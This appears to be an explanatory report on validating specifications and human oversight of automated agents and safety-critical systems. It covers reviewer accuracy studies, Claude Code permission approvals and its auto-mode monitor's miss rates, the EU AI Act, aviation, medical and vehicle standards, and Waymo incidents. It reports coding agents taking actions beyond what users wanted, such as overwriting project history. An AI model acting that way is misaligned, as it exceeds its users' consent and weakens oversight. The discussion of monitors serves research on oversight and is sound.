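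1. Save whatever is needed to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard around the system.
3. Correct whatever was at fault.
4. Have the agent revise the program again until it passes the new checks.
5. Release the new version gradually, with conditions for stopping and a tested way to undo the release.

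Suppose a snowstorm delays 200 parcels and the shop's agent refunds every delivery fee. The owner objects because she doesn't think the shop should give refunds for delays caused by weather. If the policy promises a refund for any late parcel, the requirement is at fault and she has to rewrite it. If the policy already excludes bad weather but the courier's records don't give reasons for delays, the environment model is at fault, and the shop needs better data because rewriting the policy wouldn't help.

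Krentsel and colleagues also propose two ways to tell when to consult a person before anything goes wrong. Software can search for cases where plausible readings of a requirement lead to different actions. It can also watch for cases unlike any that people have judged, such as the first refund above $1,000 after thousands below $100. If nobody is available, the agent should take only actions it can undo.

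All this is an argument and a research agenda, without measurements. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that people who see only the rare, hard cases lose the routine practice they need to handle them well.

### Judging rules in temporal logic

Researchers often assert that people can understand formal specifications. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for rules about time. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

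Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. It used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 layouts of the game, each with a specification for blue's movements. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

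A constructed example shows why this is hard:

F[0,20](at_flag) ∧ G[0,20](distance_to_red ≥ 2).

The specification requires the blue player to reach the flag at some time (F) within 20 steps and to stay at least two squares away from red at all times (G). A player can meet this sensible-sounding specification without winning, by reaching the flag and standing still, because it doesn't require the player to carry the flag home.

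Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants did lean toward "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a valid specification has to exclude every losing plan.

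Participants reviewed specifications presented as formulas, indented English and decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants with that background were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Judging assertions about programs

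In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested people on a task closer to their daily work. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each looked at ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion, written by a language model, about the function's result. They had to say whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

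One function takes two lists, l1 and l2, and returns their common elements in order and without duplicates. This was an assertion about its result, ret:

`ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

The assertion is wrong, though it looks right because it mentions both lists, sorts the values and seems to exclude duplicates. Suppose l1 is [1, 1, 2] and l2 is [1, 4], so that the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion goes through l1 and keeps every value that is also in l2 and occurs once in the result. Since l1 contains 1 twice, the assertion keeps it twice, compares [1, 1] with [1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right.

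The programmers recognized 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of incorrect ones as incorrect, no better than chance. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither general experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do well.

At these rates, approval is weak evidence that a rule is correct. Suppose 80% of an operator's formal rules are correct before review. Reviewers who performed like these programmers would approve 74% of the correct rules and 51% of the incorrect ones, so about 85% of the approved rules would be correct, only five points more than before the review.

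Most of the assertions came with an English explanation, but the explanations gave no overall benefit. Some left out one of the assertion's conditions, for example that the result contains no duplicates. Programmers who read these were less accurate than those who read exact explanations, and more confident than those who had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). If an operator has a model translate formal rules back into English, a fluent translation that drops a condition may likewise make the reader more confident and less accurate.

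Programmers who recognised an incorrect assertion also took longer over it, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97 for those who accepted it. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They only occasionally searched for one when the assertion looked fine.

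### Whether business experts would do better

Neither experiment tested someone like the shop's owner, who knows her business and loses money if a rule is wrong. The people in the capture-the-flag experiment had just learned the game. Many business rules are also simpler than the assertion about two lists. An owner can compare "amount above 500" with her written policy phrase by phrase, and the programmers tended to do well when an assertion allowed that kind of comparison. She can also spend an afternoon on a rule and ask a colleague to review it.

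The owner's task is harder in other ways. Participants in both experiments had a written statement of what the specification had to achieve, either the rules of the game or the description of the function, but the owner has to compare the formal rule with wishes she has only partly put into words. The rule may also depend on a predicate such as "defective", and the test that decides what counts as defective is in another program.

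Everyday vocabulary can mislead reviewers too. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When the formulas referred to real-world things, as business rules almost always do, these experts fell back on informal reasoning about those things.

An operator therefore can't infer much from the exact percentages about how well her own reviewers would do. The bias towards approval is more likely to apply to them, because it appeared in both experiments, which used different languages, tasks and participants. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it when they reanalysed data on students and researchers who already knew temporal logic.

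### Questions about cases instead of formulas

A reviewer who struggles with a formula may still be able to judge what it does in a particular case. Suppose the shop has two versions of its $500 refund limit, one that counts delivery fees and one that doesn't. Few owners would notice the difference in the logic, but the owner can easily say whether the agent may refund a $490 mixer and its $25 delivery fee without asking the manager, and her answer shows which version she wants.

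TiCoder, described earlier, asks such questions and roughly doubled the accuracy of 15 developers. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine questions with a readable description of the whole program. They borrow from literate programming, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's 1984 proposal that people should write programs mainly for other people to read.

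One system first turns a Python program into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the description can't skip a step as a freely written summary can. A language model then links each part of the user's request to the matching lines of the description and looks for mismatches. The user answers questions about the lines that may not match and doesn't have to read the rest. If the request was to "combine" two numbers and the program averages them, the system shows that line and asks whether the user wants an average.

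Yuan and colleagues first studied about 200 faults from each of two models. More than 80% of the faults were visible in such a description, and nearly half of the visible ones came from requests that left something unspecified. In the main test, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

In that test, though, a language model played the users. It could see the correct program when it answered the questions, so it always had a settled answer, which a shop owner may lack. The trial with real people had only eight participants and eight tasks. The participants rated the system better than TiCoder and two other methods at helping them find problems and understand the code, but it slowed them down on short tasks.

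Directing people to the right line seems to matter a great deal, probably more than the English description itself. When Yuan and colleagues removed the links between the request and the description, the success rate on a difficult set of tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%, again with simulated users. By contrast, neither the English specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment nor the explanations of assertions made people more accurate. The system does require users to answer many questions. With GPT-5.4, it asked about nine per task on general programming problems and 86 on long financial ones, although more than half of them led to a correction.

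Two other ideas still need testing. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, because a reviewer who has to choose cannot simply approve. Krentsel and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a counterexample first and asking for their own judgment before they see what the agent recommends.

### Approving actions one at a time

An operator who doesn't trust the specification could have a person approve each action instead. Coding agents offer the best evidence on how this works, because many ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

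A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands if 97% were harmless. A controlled experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. The 1,053 professional testers hired for it knew only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

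Auto mode, the monitor in which a language model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. People may be more careful with their own files, but the way they set up the software suggests that many are not. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions, and most of those permissions in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

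The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some of these rejections were surely matters of taste, and a plan is more likely than a single command to need changing. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with an occasional proposal in plain language than with a long series of technical requests. For the shop, that would mean asking the manager about the agent's approach to an unusual claim, rather than about every message and database entry that follows from it.

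Automatic review can fail too. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The requirement gap can therefore appear even in a one-sentence instruction. Anthropic advises people to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to critical systems.

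### How many reviewers an agent needs

The time human review takes depends mainly on how many actions reach a person. Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A reviewer can work on reviews for six hours a day and needs 133.5 seconds per action, the average time per question in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. The company can send every action to a reviewer or only those that a filter flags.

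Auto mode's published error rates give realistic values for two filters. Its fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full check, which adds a second review of the actions flagged by the first stage, flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

| Actions sent to a person | Number per day | Review time per day | Reviewers | Dangerous actions among them |
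|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 371 hours | 62 | 10 (0.1%) |
| Those the fast filter flags | about 860 | 32 hours | 6 | about 9 (1%) |
| Those the full check flags | about 48 | under 2 hours | 1, part-time | about 8 (17%) |

If five people reviewed every action, they could spend about 11 seconds on each. With the full check, one reviewer could spend more than two minutes on each case, and about one case in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. That might keep the reviewer alert, although the experiment with the testers did not cover this situation.

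A reviewer who performed like the testers would stop only one of the eight dangerous actions and release the other seven, which the software had already caught. It would be safer to keep a flagged action blocked unless the reviewer can give a specific reason to release it, because the reviewer's decision would then matter less.

The one or two dangerous actions that the full check misses would never reach the reviewer. Spot checks would rarely find them, since a random sample of 100 unflagged actions a day would have about a 2% chance of including one.

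When a formal rule can settle the matter, as with a limit on payments, software can apply it to all 10,000 actions with almost no extra work, and people need to examine only the rule rather than the actions. The 371 hours needed to review one day's actions would give one person about nine weeks to work on the rules. An error in a rule affects every action it covers, so that time is better spent on disputed cases than on reading and approving formulas.

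### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. A shop's refund agent would usually fall outside this category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

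- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Two people must generally confirm a match from certain remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Another article requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

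Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. A company could have people monitor an agent and give them a way to stop it. The amount of oversight would depend on the risk, the agent's autonomy and the setting. The article also doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. Warning overseers about over-reliance may not be enough, since people in the experiments were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A company could measure its own oversight the way Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally showing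 reviewers dangerous requests that the software will not carry out even if they approve them, and counting how many they refuse.

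## How safety-critical industries deal with incomplete specifications

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, was in working order, and the logic that controlled its spoilers and thrust reversers did what its designers had specified.

### The landing logic of Flight 2904

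Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after touchdown to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can cause a crash if it opens in the air. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions it used:

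- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

Other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind near the runway, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind had shifted mostly behind them, and the tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit. The aircraft touched down late and fast, on its right wheels.

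| Time after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 770 m | Right wheels touch down, at 170 knots over the ground |
| 4 seconds | 1,113 m | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 seconds | 1,525 m | Left landing gear registers contact |
| 11 seconds | 1,680 m | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 14 seconds | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 seconds | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

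For nine seconds neither condition held, and the pilots could not override the logic. The delay may have decided the outcome. The aircraft had 2,030 m of runway left at first contact, and would have needed roughly 1,800 m to stop from 170 knots at the average deceleration it later achieved, about 2.1 m/s². The margin is narrow because the spoilers and reversers took another two to five seconds to reach full effect once the software released them.

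The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew could still have broken off the landing. It listed the design as a contributing factor. It recommended that Airbus study an emergency override and that the operator's manual explain how much extra runway a fast approach needs. Later A320s extend the spoilers partway once one shock absorber is compressed and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. This reduces lift and helps press the other wheels down.

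A proof that the spoilers never extend unless the conditions hold would have been valid on the day of the crash. The designers wanted the spoilers to extend after landing, and they had to define "landed" using what sensors can measure. Their definition worked in ordinary landings but excluded a landing on a single set of wheels. In the terms used for the refund policy, the permitted set was too narrow. The obvious repair is to accept weight on either side, but that would make it easier for a faulty sensor to release the spoilers in the air.

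### Aviation

Aircraft makers now check that requirements are correct separately from checking that software is correct. ARP4754, a guideline document from the engineering society SAE that was last revised in 2023, covers the aircraft and its systems. It defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete, which is narrower than validating a finished product. Engineers validate requirements through analysis, simulation, tests, review and comparison with similar aircraft. They must also record and justify their assumptions. If a failure could be catastrophic, someone other than the requirement's author must validate the requirement.

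DO-178C, the software standard, starts from the requirements this process produces. At its strictest level, it sets 71 objectives, including tracing the code back to requirements and testing whether each condition in a decision can affect the result. Programmers often have to add requirements of their own. Under DO-178C, they must send these back to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, because a detail that looks harmless in the code may be dangerous in the aircraft.

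DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some of the reviews and tests. An applicant who uses a proof must justify the method and every assumption behind it, and show that the formal requirements correctly represent the original ones. This amounts to a review of the environment model and a check for faithfulness. Some tests on the real hardware are still necessary.

In the United States, a company applying for approval of a new design signs a statement that it has met the regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or engineers it has delegated the work to, then checks the evidence, and the agency issues the certificate.

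A separate validation process can still miss a bad assumption. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an automatic command that pushed the nose down. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to that command while a faulty sensor was also setting off several alarms.

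### Medical devices

Until 2 February 2026, US rules for medical devices explicitly required manufacturers to validate each design against "user needs and intended uses". MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 820* (2026), a copy of the regulation now in force, shows that manufacturers of most devices above low risk, and of all devices automated with software, must instead follow Clause 7.3 of the international standard ISO 13485. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the clause's test as whether the device meets its intended use.

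Manufacturers define the intended use themselves, so the new wording could give them more room to ignore what users need, though the change is probably small in practice. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) calls the old and new requirements, taken together, "substantially similar", and the FDA's manual for inspectors still lists user needs among the things a design must account for.

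Under the clause, requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of conflicts. This covers three of the four ways in which Krentsel and colleagues say requirements depart from intent, and another part of the clause deals with the fourth, change. An order to be complete doesn't tell anyone how to find what is missing, though. Joseph Tartal, in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation for manufacturers, shows how omissions come to light with an invented device that has to be "portable":

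1. The team turns "portable" into a weight of 3 lb ± 1 lb. An earlier draft said 3 lb ± 1 kg, which would have allowed anything from about 0.8 to 5.2 lb.
2. The device weighs 3.2 lb, so it meets the requirement.
3. During a review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device along with other equipment. It adds a requirement that the device fit in a standard emergency bag.
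4. The team verifies that the device fits in a packed bag.
5. For validation, Coast Guard personnel at several locations carry production units in their own bags. They report that they hardly notice the weight and that having the device there is useful.

The 3.2 lb device passed the original test, but that test did not cover whether a rescuer could carry it. The team found the missing requirement before any rescuer had tried the device, by asking who else would use it.

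A medical device manufacturer must plan validation in writing, set acceptance criteria and finish validation before releasing the product. The evidence includes clinical evaluation, laboratory testing or both. The manufacturer approves its own design, but the riskiest devices, Class III, generally also need the FDA's approval before sale. Inspectors check the manufacturer's records against the regulation, and a certificate from a private auditor does not exempt it from inspection. Tartal cites an FDA study suggesting that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989, before the US required such controls.

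### Road vehicles

Carmakers have one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another, ISO 21448, for harm that a car causes while working as designed. ISO 21448, whose current version dates from 2022, treats an insufficient specification as a source of danger in itself.

Suppose a car's steering software follows white lane markings. At some roadworks, temporary yellow lines override the white ones, which are still visible, and the car follows the white lines towards a barrier even though no part has broken. If the requirements never mentioned temporary markings, the specification was insufficient and needs a new requirement. If they did mention them but the camera couldn't distinguish yellow from white in the rain, the performance was insufficient and the car needs a better camera or recognition system.

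ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to show that the remaining risk from known hazards is acceptable. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving on varied roads until they can argue that few remain, and they keep searching after the car goes on sale. Unknown hazards are the hardest to provide evidence about because developers can't count hazards they haven't found.

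The manufacturer uses this evidence to decide whether to release the car. ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. US carmakers certify for themselves that a model meets federal safety standards, while in Europe a government authority approves the model before sale.

### Finding missing requirements with STPA

These standards all depend on somebody thinking of the missing requirement. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for prompting people to do so. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes four steps, applied here to the shop's refund agent and its $500 rule.

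**Losses and hazards.** The shop could pay money it doesn't owe, or a customer could not get money they are owed. The corresponding hazards are that the agent pays a claim twice and that a valid claim stays unpaid.

The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The owner sets the policy, the manager approves large refunds, and the agent instructs the payment system. The payment system reports whether each payment went through, and the warehouse reports which goods have arrived.

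**Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The agent's instructions to pay or credit a customer produce this table:

| What could go wrong | Example | Requirement the policy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't pay when it should | The only manager who can approve a refund is on holiday for two weeks | A deputy can approve refunds |
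| The agent pays when it shouldn't | The customer's bank has already reversed the original charge | Check for a reversed charge first |
| The agent pays too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pays for returned goods that never arrive | Wait for the warehouse's report |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It credits a customer weekly for a late sofa and carries on after delivery | End the credits on delivery |

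**Loss scenarios.** The analyst then asks why the agent might do these things. Suppose it sends an instruction to refund $300. The payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent treats the payment as failed and sends the instruction again. The customer receives $600, even though each payment complies with the $500 rule. The shop must therefore also require the agent to look up a payment's status before repeating it, and the payment system to ignore a second instruction with the same reference number.

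A shop could do this in an afternoon, before the agent has made any mistakes. STPA also makes people look for bad cases first, which the programmers who judged assertions rarely did when a rule looked right. But the examples still come from the analyst's knowledge, so someone who has never heard of a bank reversing a charge may leave that row empty and conclude that there is no hazard.

According to the handbook, STPA has found more hazards than older methods in comparisons, and in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. These reports come from the method's developers and don't show how many hazards STPA missed.

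### Safety cases and the assumptions behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A typical case has a main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each. It also lists the argument's assumptions, so it can include a proof as one piece of evidence and state the environment model that the proof relies on.

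For the shop, one claim might be that no refund above $500 goes out without a manager's approval. The evidence would be a proof about the monitor. The case would also state the assumption that the staff directory is correct. That assumption failed when Sam moved to the warehouse but kept his old permissions.

Operators can check such assumptions while the system is running. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, ties measurements to the claims in a safety case and sets a limit for each. The shop could count the former managers who still have approval rights and treat even one as a breach. A breach means part of the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has lost money yet.

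The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open, and a careful analysis should have caught the danger that led to the fire.

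Leveson argued in 2011 that this is a general problem of confirmation bias, and that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Some newer methods build this in by recording possible objections, called defeaters, which must be answered or accepted as remaining doubts. This helps only if someone with a reason to find faults writes the objections, and the team that wants to launch the refund agent on Monday is unlikely to write good ones.

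### Putting a safe distance into a formula

All these methods are harder to apply to automated driving, because a car meets far more kinds of situation than a landing system or a pacemaker. Traffic law also mixes exact rules with standards. German law, for example, generally requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly, and forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. When Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic in 2020, they had to decide what counted as hard braking and as a compelling reason.

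Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known attempt to do this for safe driving as a whole. It expresses principles such as "do not hit the car in front" and "right of way is given, not taken" as mathematical conditions. For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

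d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B)

The symbols mean:

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most the front car might brake.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, in the worst case. The last term subtracts the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then:

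d = 15 + 0.25 + 961/8 − 900/16 ≈ 79 m.

If the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this distance and responds as the rules require cannot run into the one in front. But the result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 39 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 127 m |

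Britain's Highway Code advises leaving a gap of at least two seconds in good conditions, which is 60 m at this speed. The same formula can therefore be more or less cautious than ordinary advice, depending on how hard the developer assumes the car will brake. The proof is valid either way, so somebody has to justify the figures chosen, as with the broker's credit limit. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions such models need about other road users but doesn't prescribe the numbers.

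Weather makes the choice harder. In 2019 Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out that the formula's guarantee depends on the road's grip, slope and bends and on the state of the brakes. If the rear car reaches a patch of ice that the front car has already crossed, a distance calculated for dry asphalt will be too short. A developer could assume ice everywhere, but the car would then leave gaps so long that other drivers would constantly move into them.

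RSS also defines only how a car must behave to avoid causing an accident. Other people may still drive into a car that follows its rules. A regulator might want more, such as a car that slows down beside a driver who is weaving between lanes.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a general standard for self-driving vehicles instead of a formula. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from the law on dangerous and careless driving, where courts use it to judge people. It does not settle in advance how it applies to every situation. The standard also differs from average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

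The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft principles for consultation. The department had asked what careful and competent driving is, but no clear definition emerged. People described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather, so the draft lists ten principles about behaviour, including obeying traffic law and temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and responding safely to the emergency services. Examiners can observe this behaviour, and the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped to adapt its assessment of human drivers for automated vehicles.

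The department rejected a numerical target, partly because trials in Britain will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it kills no more people per mile than US drivers did. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million. Testing the rate of less severe crashes takes fewer miles because they are more common, but a minister can still learn little from them about a vehicle that has not yet been on British roads.

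Avoiding numbers makes a specification vague. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's objections to a draft that says vehicles should "seek to minimise" risk and be "considerate around" vulnerable people. The firm wants stricter duties. Stricter wording still wouldn't settle how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist, and a manufacturer couldn't prove compliance with either version. One respondent to the department's earlier request for views warned that a higher standard might make human drivers more aggressive if the cars seemed too cautious.

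The transport secretary must take the principles into account when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, based on evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company remains responsible for its compliance, and the secretary must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform against the principles.

None of this is in force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that Parliament must approve the final version and that another consultation, on the wider rules, is due around the turn of the year. Uber and the British company Wayve have carried passengers in London since 3 September, but with a safety driver in each car. Anthony Gold's *Who Is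 Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) says that no fully autonomous vehicles are yet available on British roads.

### Waymo and the construction zones

Experience in California shows why a regulator might want both statistics and judgments about behaviour. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service. The research found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Yet Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into motorway construction zones.

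Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several such incidents. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars might wrongly give priority to avoiding other hazards or might not recognise the construction zone. In ISO 21448's terms, the first problem looks like an insufficient specification, because nobody had ranked the two dangers correctly for this situation, and the second is insufficient performance.

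Waymo's driverless cars returned to freeways in July after a software update. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

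The safe-distance formula would not have helped much, because a car can keep the correct distance from every vehicle, cone and worker around it while driving down a closed lane. The British draft would cover both kinds of incident under its principles on roadworks and the emergency services, but it doesn't explain how a car should recognise an unusual closure. The low rate of serious crashes doesn't excuse the failures either, since workers in a closed lane reasonably expect no traffic there.

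California's order will stand until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will review evidence about how the cars respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The earlier update evidently did not fix every case, so a test at the sites of past incidents would be weak evidence. Waymo needs to show that its cars can handle closures they have never seen.

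### Learned components and AI agents

Some of these practices fit software that learns from examples better than others do, and DO-178C fits it badly. It calls for engineers to trace code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can say which requirement a particular number inside a neural network serves. Its tests of decisions in the code also lose much of their value, because a network performs nearly the same multiplications whatever it has learned.

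Regulators and standards bodies have responded by asking for evidence about data and use:

- ISO/PAS 8800, published at the end of 2024, extends the two road-vehicle standards to AI components. Developers must specify what the training and test data have to cover, and look for dangerous gaps in them.
- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance for AI in November 2025, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers have to describe the conditions in which a learned component will operate and show that its data represent them.
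- FDA guidance from August 2025 lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices plan changes in advance. The manufacturer describes how it may update the model and which tests each new version must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.
- A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving requires a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, as well as monitoring in service. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

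These documents mostly assume a component with a defined job, such as recognising pedestrians or finding tumours in scans. An agent built on a general-purpose language model can receive any request someone can put into words, so its operating conditions are much harder to describe. A shop can narrow the job by giving the agent only a few tools, as in the benchmarks for narrow agents, but customers can still write anything.

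Safety cases are easier to apply to AI. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are expected to justify in writing why the risks are acceptable and to state foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with its assumptions listed. But it covers severe, large-scale risks from the model, so a shop can't use it to judge whether its agent handles refunds properly.

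Aviation also has a close counterpart to the runtime monitors for agents. ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017, describes how to combine a complex function that nobody can fully verify with a simple monitor and a trusted backup. The backup takes over if the function is about to leave its safe limits. An aircraft's backup can often fly level or return to base. The refund agent's equivalent is to pay nothing and call the manager, which protects the shop's money but doesn't help a customer with a valid claim if the manager doesn't answer.

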